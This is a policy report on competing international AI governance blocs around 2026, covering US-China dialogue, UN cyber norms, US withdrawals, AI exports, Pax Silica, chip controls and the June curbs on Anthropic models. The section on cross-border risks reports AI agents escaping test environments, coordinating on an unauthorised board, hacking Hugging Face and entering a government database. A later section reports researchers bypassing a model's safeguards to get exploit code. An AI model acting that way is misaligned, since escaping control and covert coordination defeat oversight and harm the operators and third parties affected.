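# Rival International AI Governance Blocs and Their Prospects for Coordinating on AI Risk

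## What are the AI governance blocs, and what would coordinating on risk mean?

Governments have no common rules for artificial intelligence (AI). As of December 2026, the United States, whose companies build the most capable systems, rejects global rules altogether. China has founded its own intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Many European governments want binding safety rules that neither the United States nor China has endorsed. The American and Chinese governments are nonetheless discussing AI risk in a dialogue they set up in September 2026.

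At the UN General Assembly in New York that same month, President Donald Trump said the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on the leading countries to share information about emerging safety risks and had proposed a multilateral framework, open to all states, for managing them. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had also urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, but the United States and China both abstained, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but its abstention suggests that this openness does not extend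 to binding measures.

A governance bloc is a group of states that tend to back the same institutions, rules and suppliers for AI. These groups are looser than the word "bloc" suggests. Pax Silica, for instance, is an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including the European Union, Germany and Kazakhstan. The EU therefore belongs to an American-led supply-chain group even though it applies its own binding AI Act and the White House expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models in the US. Some companies turn to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or too expensive, and some combine the two.

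Governments also act outside blocs. In *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation distinguishes three scales at which governments now work: groups of like-minded states, the limited arrangement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes in which every state has a seat.

### Norms, standards, treaties and laws

Governments use several kinds of instrument for AI, some far more binding than others. A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, usually without legal force. In November 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No court enforces that understanding, and a government that broke it would mainly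 damage its own reputation.

A technical standard is an agreed specification for building, testing or managing a product or process, and is usually voluntary until a law or contract requires it. In the summer of 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard from their joint AI committee. This was part of a wider effort to turn the general duties in the EU's AI Act into specifications engineers can follow.

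A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Its parties commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Domestic law binds people and companies within one jurisdiction. For example, the reporting provisions in California's SB 53 cover four categories of risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Binding law can still change, as when the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

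UN General Assembly resolutions belong with the norms because they are not binding. In 2024 the Assembly passed two on AI, both without a vote. The US-led resolution in March called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, urged governments to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and left out military uses. The China-led resolution in July focused on capacity building, which means training, computing access and technical help for countries that lack them. It also called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase that fits Beijing's complaints about American export controls on advanced chips.

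Each government backed the other's resolution. One consensus could then cover safety and rights as well as access, partly because neither resolution was binding. China's theme of capacity building still appeals to governments. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

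### Who leads at the frontier

American companies lead Chinese ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index built to track them over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), scored 337. The paper measures each gap in days, looking back to when a public proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi was 93 days behind an earlier Claude model by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Chinese models lead among those that anyone can download.

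The 93-day figure comes from one index, which compares only released models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag also looks longer in cyber capabilities, where it matters more for security. In October 2026 the top open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, lagged by four to seven months. The estimate is a range because GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but like one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

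Hardware is more unevenly divided between the United States and China than models are. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI that Tanner and colleagues cite. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most of the computing power that frontier AI depends on. But it would have to cover two very different industries. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

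### Risks that cross borders

Misuse is the clearest case. Software makers often publish the fix for a security flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox web browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group in any country could download the model and try this on users in any other country.

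Biological weapons raise the same problem with higher stakes, since an engineered pathogen could spread well beyond the country where it was made. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked governments there to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both were warning about what may happen, whereas the Firefox attacks already work.

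Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they fail to stop it in time. The Center on International Cooperation recounts two cases from 2026. In July, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Neither case was a catastrophe, but in the second an American company's system intruded on a foreign government. People disagree sharply about how far such events could go. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, while Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax".

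Military escalation is inherently a risk between states. An AI system might set off or speed up an attack before any commander has judged the situation. A government might also misread an accident. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have little way to tell whether it was a runaway test or espionage, and they might have to decide quickly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that one purpose of the US–China dialogue is to avoid "misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

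One state's precautions cannot contain these dangers. An American safety law does not apply to a copy of a Chinese model on a server in a third country, and Beijing cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the guardrails that a developer built into an open-weight model, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Agents that escape their operators can cross borders over computer networks. A developer that slows down as a precaution can also lose ground to rivals that do not. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

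Some American officials draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. Bessent has argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. This is partly right, because if a closed American model can find a class of software flaws half a year before an open-weight model can, defenders have half a year to repair them. But the lead provides only that time, and it does not protect against failures in the leader's own laboratories, where the Hugging Face attack began.

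### Five levels of coordination

"Coordinating on risk" can mean anything from a conversation to an inspection regime, and treating these as one thing causes much confusion. The five levels below are ordered roughly by how much they require of a government.

1. Exchanging views. Governments explain to each other what they fear and how they see the technology. The US–China dialogue has this as its stated purpose. The White House and China's State Council both announced it as a forum on "risks and benefits", in nearly the same words, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, shows by quoting the two texts. The White House text calls the subject "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's official term for AI in general, and the Chinese text keeps "AI".

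2. Warning of incidents. One government alerts another to a serious event involving an AI system, over a direct line known as an incident channel. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to create one. A channel of this kind needs some shared idea of what counts as an incident, and a willingness to admit to failures that might embarrass a national champion.

3. Sharing test methods. Governments compare how they measure what a model can do and how it might fail. In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A British and an American case shows the use of comparable tests. AISI judged GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of its evaluation, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately concluded that it probably was when it came out, though well short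 of the strongest closed American models.

4. Parallel restraint. Each side holds back from something on the understanding that the other will do the same, and nobody inspects. The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI is the current example. In Bessent's account, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

5. Verified limits. The parties accept a defined limit and a means of checking that each keeps to it. Washington and Beijing have nothing of this kind for AI. The model usually comes from nuclear arms control: under a treaty of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let inspectors visit each other's bases to confirm it.

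Governments do not have to reach these levels in order. Trump and Xi declared a form of parallel restraint in November 2026, when the exchange of test methods was still only expected. A promise that nobody can check may be easier to make than a working exchange between testing laboratories is to set up, because the exchange requires staff, trust and some disclosure. The incident channel also began as an announcement; *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

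The widest gap is between the fourth level and the fifth, because verification requires a state to let a rival inspect its AI systems. Amodei asked the Security Council to work out how to verify models' capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". That position allows talks, warnings and even promises between two governments, but leaves very little room for an international inspectorate.

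## How has the United States changed its part in international work on AI and cyber norms?

Over two decades, successive American administrations helped to shape and draft global norms for how states treat each other's computer networks. They also helped to pay for the training that lets smaller countries apply these cyber norms. Since 2025 the Trump administration has left several organisations that support this work, but it has kept most of the legal positions. On AI it has gone further and rejected global rules as such, with Michael Kratsios warning the Security Council against "global governance" of the technology.

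### What the United States helped to build

Cyber security has been on the UN's agenda since 1998. From 2004 the main forum was the Group of Governmental Experts, a panel of officials from a limited number of states, which could publish a report only if every member agreed. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and the 2015 group added 11 voluntary norms. Both groups included American, Chinese and Russian experts. Under the norms, a state should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm its cyber emergency response teams, or knowingly let attackers use its own territory.

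Russia has long wanted a binding treaty. Its delegation was still pressing for "legally binding agreements" in July 2026, according to *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian information-security association NAIIS. The United States has answered that existing law, including the UN Charter's limits on the use of force, already covers cyber operations, and that states should work out how the law applies and follow the voluntary norms. American diplomats therefore object whenever a UN text implies that the law has gaps, because a gap would be an argument for a treaty.

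In 2018 Russia won approval for an open-ended working group, which every UN member could join. A second such group finished in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Its full name is more than 20 words long because it merges rival Russian and French titles. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* calls it a "wonderfully awkward amalgamation". Meyer (2026) observes in *Global Cyber Security* that agreement took four years, during which technology and great-power rivalry outpaced the diplomacy.

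The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. All member states meet in a plenary each year, and two smaller thematic groups take up specific threats and capacity building. A review conference in the fifth year can change how the body works, though not whether it continues. Every decision needs consensus, which gives each state a veto. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that a permanent body lacks the deadline that pushed the old working groups to reach their agreements.

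The United States does accept binding rules on cybercrime. American officials helped draft the Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty that the Senate approved in 2006. It obliges about 80 countries to outlaw hacking and computer fraud and to preserve electronic evidence for each other's police. Russia never joined, and in 2017 it proposed a UN convention on cybercrime, with support from China, Iran and Venezuela (Linzer and Bhatia, 2026, *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation*). The United States and its allies fought for human rights safeguards, and the General Assembly adopted a compromise in December 2024. Civil society groups still feared that governments would use the new convention to suppress dissent. The United States did not block its adoption, but did not sign when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The State Department said then that it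 was still reviewing the text.

### The order of 7 January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The order followed a review of American memberships and treaties that he had commissioned in February 2025. Trump directed agencies to act "as soon as possible" in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). For the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The review is still open, so more withdrawals may follow. Many of the organisations work on climate, trade or development, but three work on cyber security or freedom online.

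The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) matches countries that need help with cyber security to those that can give it. It has more than 260 members and partners, including over 60 governments as well as companies and universities. The United States helped to found it, sat on its steering committee and paid for projects in the Western Balkans, the Pacific and Southeast Asia, according to Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*. The article is by a former president of the forum who had earlier helped to launch it while in government, so it is hardly neutral, but it does explain how the United States benefited. Attackers often route their operations through countries with weak defences to hide their origin, and a trained incident response team in such a country can help American investigators.

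The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of 42 governments that oppose censorship and internet shutdowns. The United States was a founding member and chaired it in 2023, when the coalition's priorities included human rights safeguards for AI. It contributed largely through its diplomatic influence. In 2022, for instance, it led a statement by all the members condemning Iran for shutting down the internet during mass protests.

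The third body, the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, grew out of a joint declaration by the EU and NATO. It trains officials to deal with attacks that combine methods, such as a disinformation campaign timed to coincide with a hack of an election authority. The United States was among its first members, and Just Security expects the loss of American expertise and intelligence to affect the centre most.

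The administration gave no separate reasons for leaving these three. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the 66 bodies together as "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run", in a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump pulls US out of international cyber orgs*. He added that some threatened American "sovereignty, freedoms, and general prosperity". He also said that many international organisations "now serve a globalist project", The Jerusalem Post reported. In a later essay he complained of "hundreds of opaque international organizations", many with overlapping mandates, according to Fox News' *State Department declares international bureaucracies no longer get blank checks from US*. Rubio denied that the country was turning its back on the world and said it would lead reform and support institutions that deliver results, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Marco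 Rubio explains US withdrawal*.

These reasons fit some of the three bodies better than others. The Freedom Online Coalition exists to fight censorship, which the administration also says it opposes. The GFCE places no limits on what the United States may do. However, it helped run a fellowship for women in cyber diplomacy, partly with American money, which may have counted against it, given Rubio's complaint about "gender equity" campaigns. The charge of waste is harder to assess, because the administration published no findings on any of the three.

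### What stayed in place

The withdrawals did not include the UN cyber framework itself. In *Resetting Cyber Relations with the United States*, Pawlak and Painter (2026), a Carnegie Europe scholar and a former State Department cyber coordinator, write that the United States still says international law applies in cyberspace, supports the voluntary norms and opposes a binding treaty on state behaviour. It takes part in the Global Mechanism and has not questioned the body's legitimacy. The January list includes one Council of Europe body, the Venice Commission, which gives legal advice on democracy and rights, but not the Budapest Convention. It also omits the larger bodies that shape cyber governance, as The Record noted at the time in *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties*.

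American diplomats have kept their old positions in the Mechanism and added new objections. When the working group closed in July 2025, the United States joined the consensus but dissociated itself from paragraphs on gender and on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to Digital Watch. At the Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026, the American delegate called the new body a "milestone" and promised to engage with it, but opposed any expansion of its mandate, any suggestion of gaps in international law and any new binding obligations. The delegate again rejected the word "gender" and described the development goals as "inconsistent with U.S. sovereignty", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Women gave 34 of the 68 statements at that stage of the session, many of them supported by the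 fellowship that the United States had helped to fund.

The delegate also asked states not to reopen the rules on which companies, researchers and charities may attend. The United States had wanted more generous rules but accepted the compromise of July 2025, under which any one state can bar an applicant from the plenary without giving a reason. Within weeks, states had blocked 50 of 92 applicants, and Russia alone had objected to 43. Canada, the EU, Mexico, New Zealand and others protested when the plenary opened in July, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The Russian delegate correctly replied that the rules allowed the objections.

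American military operations have also strained these positions. In July the Iranian delegate told the plenary, according to a United Nations transcript, that his country had suffered more than 100 cyberattacks a day during the American and Israeli campaign that began in February 2026, some of them against schools, universities and banks. The figure is Iran's own, and its delegation had an obvious reason to give a high one. But Pawlak and Painter, who are more sympathetic to the United States, also expect American cyber operations in Iran and Venezuela to make it harder for Washington to present itself as a champion of international law.

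### Continuity without leadership

Pawlak and Painter sum up the American position as "institutional continuity without institutional leadership". By leadership they mean the work of running a negotiation. American diplomats used to keep the loose group of democracies that favour the voluntary norms united, and they struck the bargains with Russia and China that made consensus possible. A government can stop doing this work without changing any of its legal positions. The group has given way under pressure before. Its members proposed an ambitious "programme of action" to put the norms into practice, but Russia, China and their partners weakened it before it became the Global Mechanism.

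The two authors do not blame all of this on Trump. They concede that American doubts about UN cyber talks are "neither new nor unwarranted", because forums that need agreement from rival powers make slow progress at best. Earlier administrations also turned to like-minded partners when they wanted to punish an attacker. But the authors think Washington used to combine those partnerships with UN talks and no longer does.

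They set out four ways for the EU and similar governments to respond. Under the first, containment, allies accept that the United States will take part selectively, and they steer the UN talks towards practical subjects it cares about, such as ransomware and the protection of infrastructure. This keeps the United States involved, but it may also limit the UN's role to what the United States finds useful. The second, appeasement, is milder than its name suggests. Allies would do the practical work with the United States in small groups outside the UN and bring the lessons back to the UN talks. They already do so in the G7's cyber expert group and in the Tallinn Mechanism, which coordinates civilian cyber aid to Ukraine.

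Under confrontation, allies would openly defend UN norms against American positions that weaken them. That might prevent backsliding, but it requires unity these governments have rarely shown, and it could drive away the United States, the strongest counterweight to Russia and China. Under replacement, Europeans, middle powers and regional organisations would take over the funding and organising. Pawlak and Painter see "little evidence" that so many leaders could agree. They prefer the first two options as long as Washington stays.

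Events since March suggest that some replacement is happening anyway. The chair chose officials from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands to run the two thematic groups. China's response to their appointment also shows how hard the job is. China told the July plenary that nobody had ever appointed such facilitators without consensus, according to a United Nations transcript, and it objected to letting the chair select whichever topics seemed to have the most support. The groups hold their first meetings on 7–11 December 2026.

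### Does leaving cede ground to China?

Linzer and Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argue that American absence invites authoritarian governments to take over international institutions. Their main evidence is the UN cybercrime convention. Members of the Freedom Online Coalition publicly committed to defending human rights in those negotiations, and the coalition's advisory network gave outside experts a way to lobby governments, including the US government. They think that without these efforts, Russia could have pushed its version through in full.

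The example is a good one because the rules of that negotiation allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the text if consensus failed, so a government needed allies to win. It applies less well to the Global Mechanism, where one objection is enough to stop a proposal. The United States can block a binding treaty on cyber operations there whether or not it belongs to the coalition. But to get a proposal adopted, it would need the partners it used to organise.

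China also cannot simply replace the United States in the groups it has left. It could hardly join a coalition against internet censorship, or a centre that serves EU and NATO members. Its opportunity is to provide practical help. Just Security warns that countries that lose access to American expertise may turn to Russia or China for it, and some of the American projects in the Pacific and Southeast Asia were partly meant to limit Chinese interference. Such a shift is plausible, but the article only forecasts it and names no country that has switched.

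Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, is less alarmed. Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact* summarises his view that the coalition and the forum had little institutional power, and that the United States remains in the bodies that coordinate networks and set technical standards. He thinks the US government is becoming more selective and may prefer to give cyber assistance country by country. He worries more about two UN bodies on the list, the trade and development agency UNCTAD and the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. They host talks on digital trade and data that matter to developing countries, and those talks may lose money and momentum without the United States.

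Kurbalija is probably right about formal power, since none of the three cyber bodies could bind anyone. The case for bilateral help is weaker, because the administration has also cut the means of giving it. It dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025, and Just Security describes deep cuts at CISA, the domestic cyber security agency. Cyber aid continues to Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkans, but an agreement between Washington and one recipient cannot show dozens of donors what the others are already funding, as the GFCE did.

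The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts the administration's right to leave but criticises it for offering no replacement. Its *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* calls the review of memberships "a legitimate exercise of strategic leadership", but warns that others will fill the gap if the United States does not. It proposes three formats: a small coalition with trusted European partners, modelled on the Five Eyes intelligence alliance; new subgroups within bodies such as the G7; or an international cyber body under the US National Cyber Director, inspired by Trump's Board of Peace. All three would suit early warning among rich allies but would do much less for capacity building, because the countries that most need training would not be members.

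### From cyber norms to AI

American policy on AI has changed more sharply since the US-led General Assembly resolution of March 2024. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and the American delegation declined to sign the closing declaration. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, but at that point it still told officials to use their position in those bodies to argue for "international AI governance approaches" that encourage innovation and reflect American values.

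Two months later, the United States objected to the idea of global AI governance itself. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." That same month the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. When Trump attacked a "globalist scheme" at the General Assembly in September 2026, he was repeating established policy in stronger language.

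Trump repeated this position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. He said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though its account describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by many states but not to arrangements between two.

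The United States defends global voluntary norms in cyber security and resists only binding ones, but it rejects a global framework for AI altogether. One reason may be that American officials spent years shaping the cyber norms, which also help them argue against a Russian treaty. The 2024 AI resolution, by contrast, was barely a year old when the administration changed course, and most of the AI frameworks now on offer come from other governments and the UN.

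AI and cyber norms will be difficult to keep apart. The working group's final report in 2025 already called for securing AI systems and their training data, according to IISD. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who chairs the Global Mechanism, also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. New Zealand has proposed that the Mechanism study how AI affects cyber security and leave AI governance to other forums. The United States could probably accept that. But under one of the 11 norms, states should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws, and AI models now find such flaws in large numbers. If governments agree on how that norm applies to the companies that run those models, they will have set an expectation for AI developers in a forum where the United States still has a seat and a veto.

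## What does the United States offer in place of multilateral rules?

The Trump administration offers other countries American technology. A government that builds its AI systems on American chips, cloud services and models also accepts the security terms attached to them, and its engineers learn American tools and habits. If enough countries do this, American practice in building and running AI becomes standard without a treaty. The administration can also withhold the technology, as it did in June 2026 with the most advanced models and in November 2026 with chips in overseas data centres.

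The White House set out this strategy in the international part of its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told officials to export the full range of American AI products to any country willing to join an American-led alliance, reasoning that countries it did not supply would turn to rivals. It also told them to enforce chip controls more strictly, press allies to adopt matching controls and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Much of this work fell to the Commerce Department, which had to promote AI exports while tightening the enforcement of chip controls.

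### From export package to dependence

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the plan, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. The program promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a customer needs to run AI. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* lists chips and servers, data pipelines, models, security systems and cloud services among the contents. Few companies make all of these, so several apply together as a consortium. If the Commerce Department designates their package, American officials present it to foreign buyers as a standing offer, under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*.

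Under the program, a health ministry that wants an AI system for its hospitals, for example, can buy one package that an American embassy recommends. Without the program, the ministry would have to find a chip supplier, a data centre operator and a model developer, and make their products work together.

The United States also offers financing. Designated consortia get priority for federal credit and faster reviews of their export licences, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The executive order also mentions loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. A ministry that cannot pay for a data centre up front may choose the American offer because the credit is cheaper, even if a rival's equipment costs less.

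The ministry then accepts licence conditions. Advanced AI chips are controlled goods, and American law still applies to them after they leave the United States. The ministry may need Washington's permission to resell them, move them to another country or rent them to certain customers.

Dependence builds more slowly. Software written for one company's chips often needs rewriting for another's, staff train on particular tools, and years of records collect in one provider's cloud. Eventually the supplier can change its terms and most customers will accept them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A hospital abroad that wanted to use the model had to accept this American company's terms for its data.

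In an International Trade Administration announcement, William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary in charge of the program, said he wants the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". Consortia had submitted 78 applications when the application window closed on 30 June 2026, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That figure reflects interest among sellers, who stand to gain cheap credit and official promotion, and does not show how many foreign governments want to buy.

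### Pax Silica

Alongside the exports program, which deals with customers, the United States organises suppliers through Pax Silica. The State Department launched it to reduce dependence on China for the minerals, energy, chips and equipment that AI requires. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India joined early in 2026. Ten more parties signed at a second summit in Washington on 25 June.

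Pax Silica's commitments are political and fairly general. When the EU signed in June, it agreed to work with partners on AI and supply chain security, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Some Indian commentators had described the group as a club that could cut outsiders off from chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department had always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors.

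The June summit also produced a declaration on AI regulation. Nearly three dozen countries signed it, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration is a non-binding norm that favours pro-growth policies over strict rules. The US administration rejects global governance of AI, but it is gathering governments behind an international position on how to govern it. The signatories outnumber Pax Silica's 24 members, which suggests that the position appeals to some countries outside the supply-chain group.

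Practical results are harder to find. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, announced Pax Pass, a project for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama, but it had not started as of June, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* criticises the group from a European point of view, arguing that a divided Europe suits American interests. At first the Netherlands, home of ASML and its indispensable chipmaking machines, was inside the group while the EU was only a guest. The EU has since signed, which weakens that objection, but signing did not give Europe the common semiconductor policy that Elcano thinks it lacks.

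### How the chip controls work

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, to sell powerful chips to restricted countries. The Bureau rates chips by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. The controls also cover many chips made abroad using American technology, so they apply to the Taiwanese factories that make most of Nvidia's products.

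The H200 is the best American chip that Chinese companies may buy. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a licence for chips of this class. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales in return for 25% of the proceeds, and the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score well above that, so Chinese companies still cannot buy them.

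Chinese companies could still rent chips they were unable to buy, for example by training a model over the internet at a data centre in Malaysia. The administration restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

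"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. That is a small cluster compared with the tens of thousands of chips companies use for frontier training. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. It also applies based on where the customer is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. An operator that imports chips for local customers needs a licence if it later offers a Chinese customer capacity above the threshold. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

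The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Most deliveries to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore expand more easily than a Malaysian competitor, which gives local customers another reason to rent from the American company.

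The administration says that remote access had become a way around the limits on physical shipments and that the rule aligns the controls on both (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the same release. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never before seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau had not written. Bessent also speaks for the administration on the AI dialogue with China, so his Treasury is now involved in both the restrictions and the talks.

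The November rule formally repealed most of President Joe Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted every country into tiers for access to chips. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule after allies and companies protested. The repeal also removed an export control category for AI model weights. That category might have mattered in June, when the government decided to restrict a model for the first time.

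### The June restrictions on American models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cyber security. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

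Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find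 the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, found the safeguards very strong. The government soon reversed its decision.

The reversal took 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations in the United States. On 30 June he withdrew the whole order, citing a new assessment of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Both models became available again the next day, Fable 5 worldwide and Mythos 5 still only to approved partners. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the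 government early access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious failures of its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

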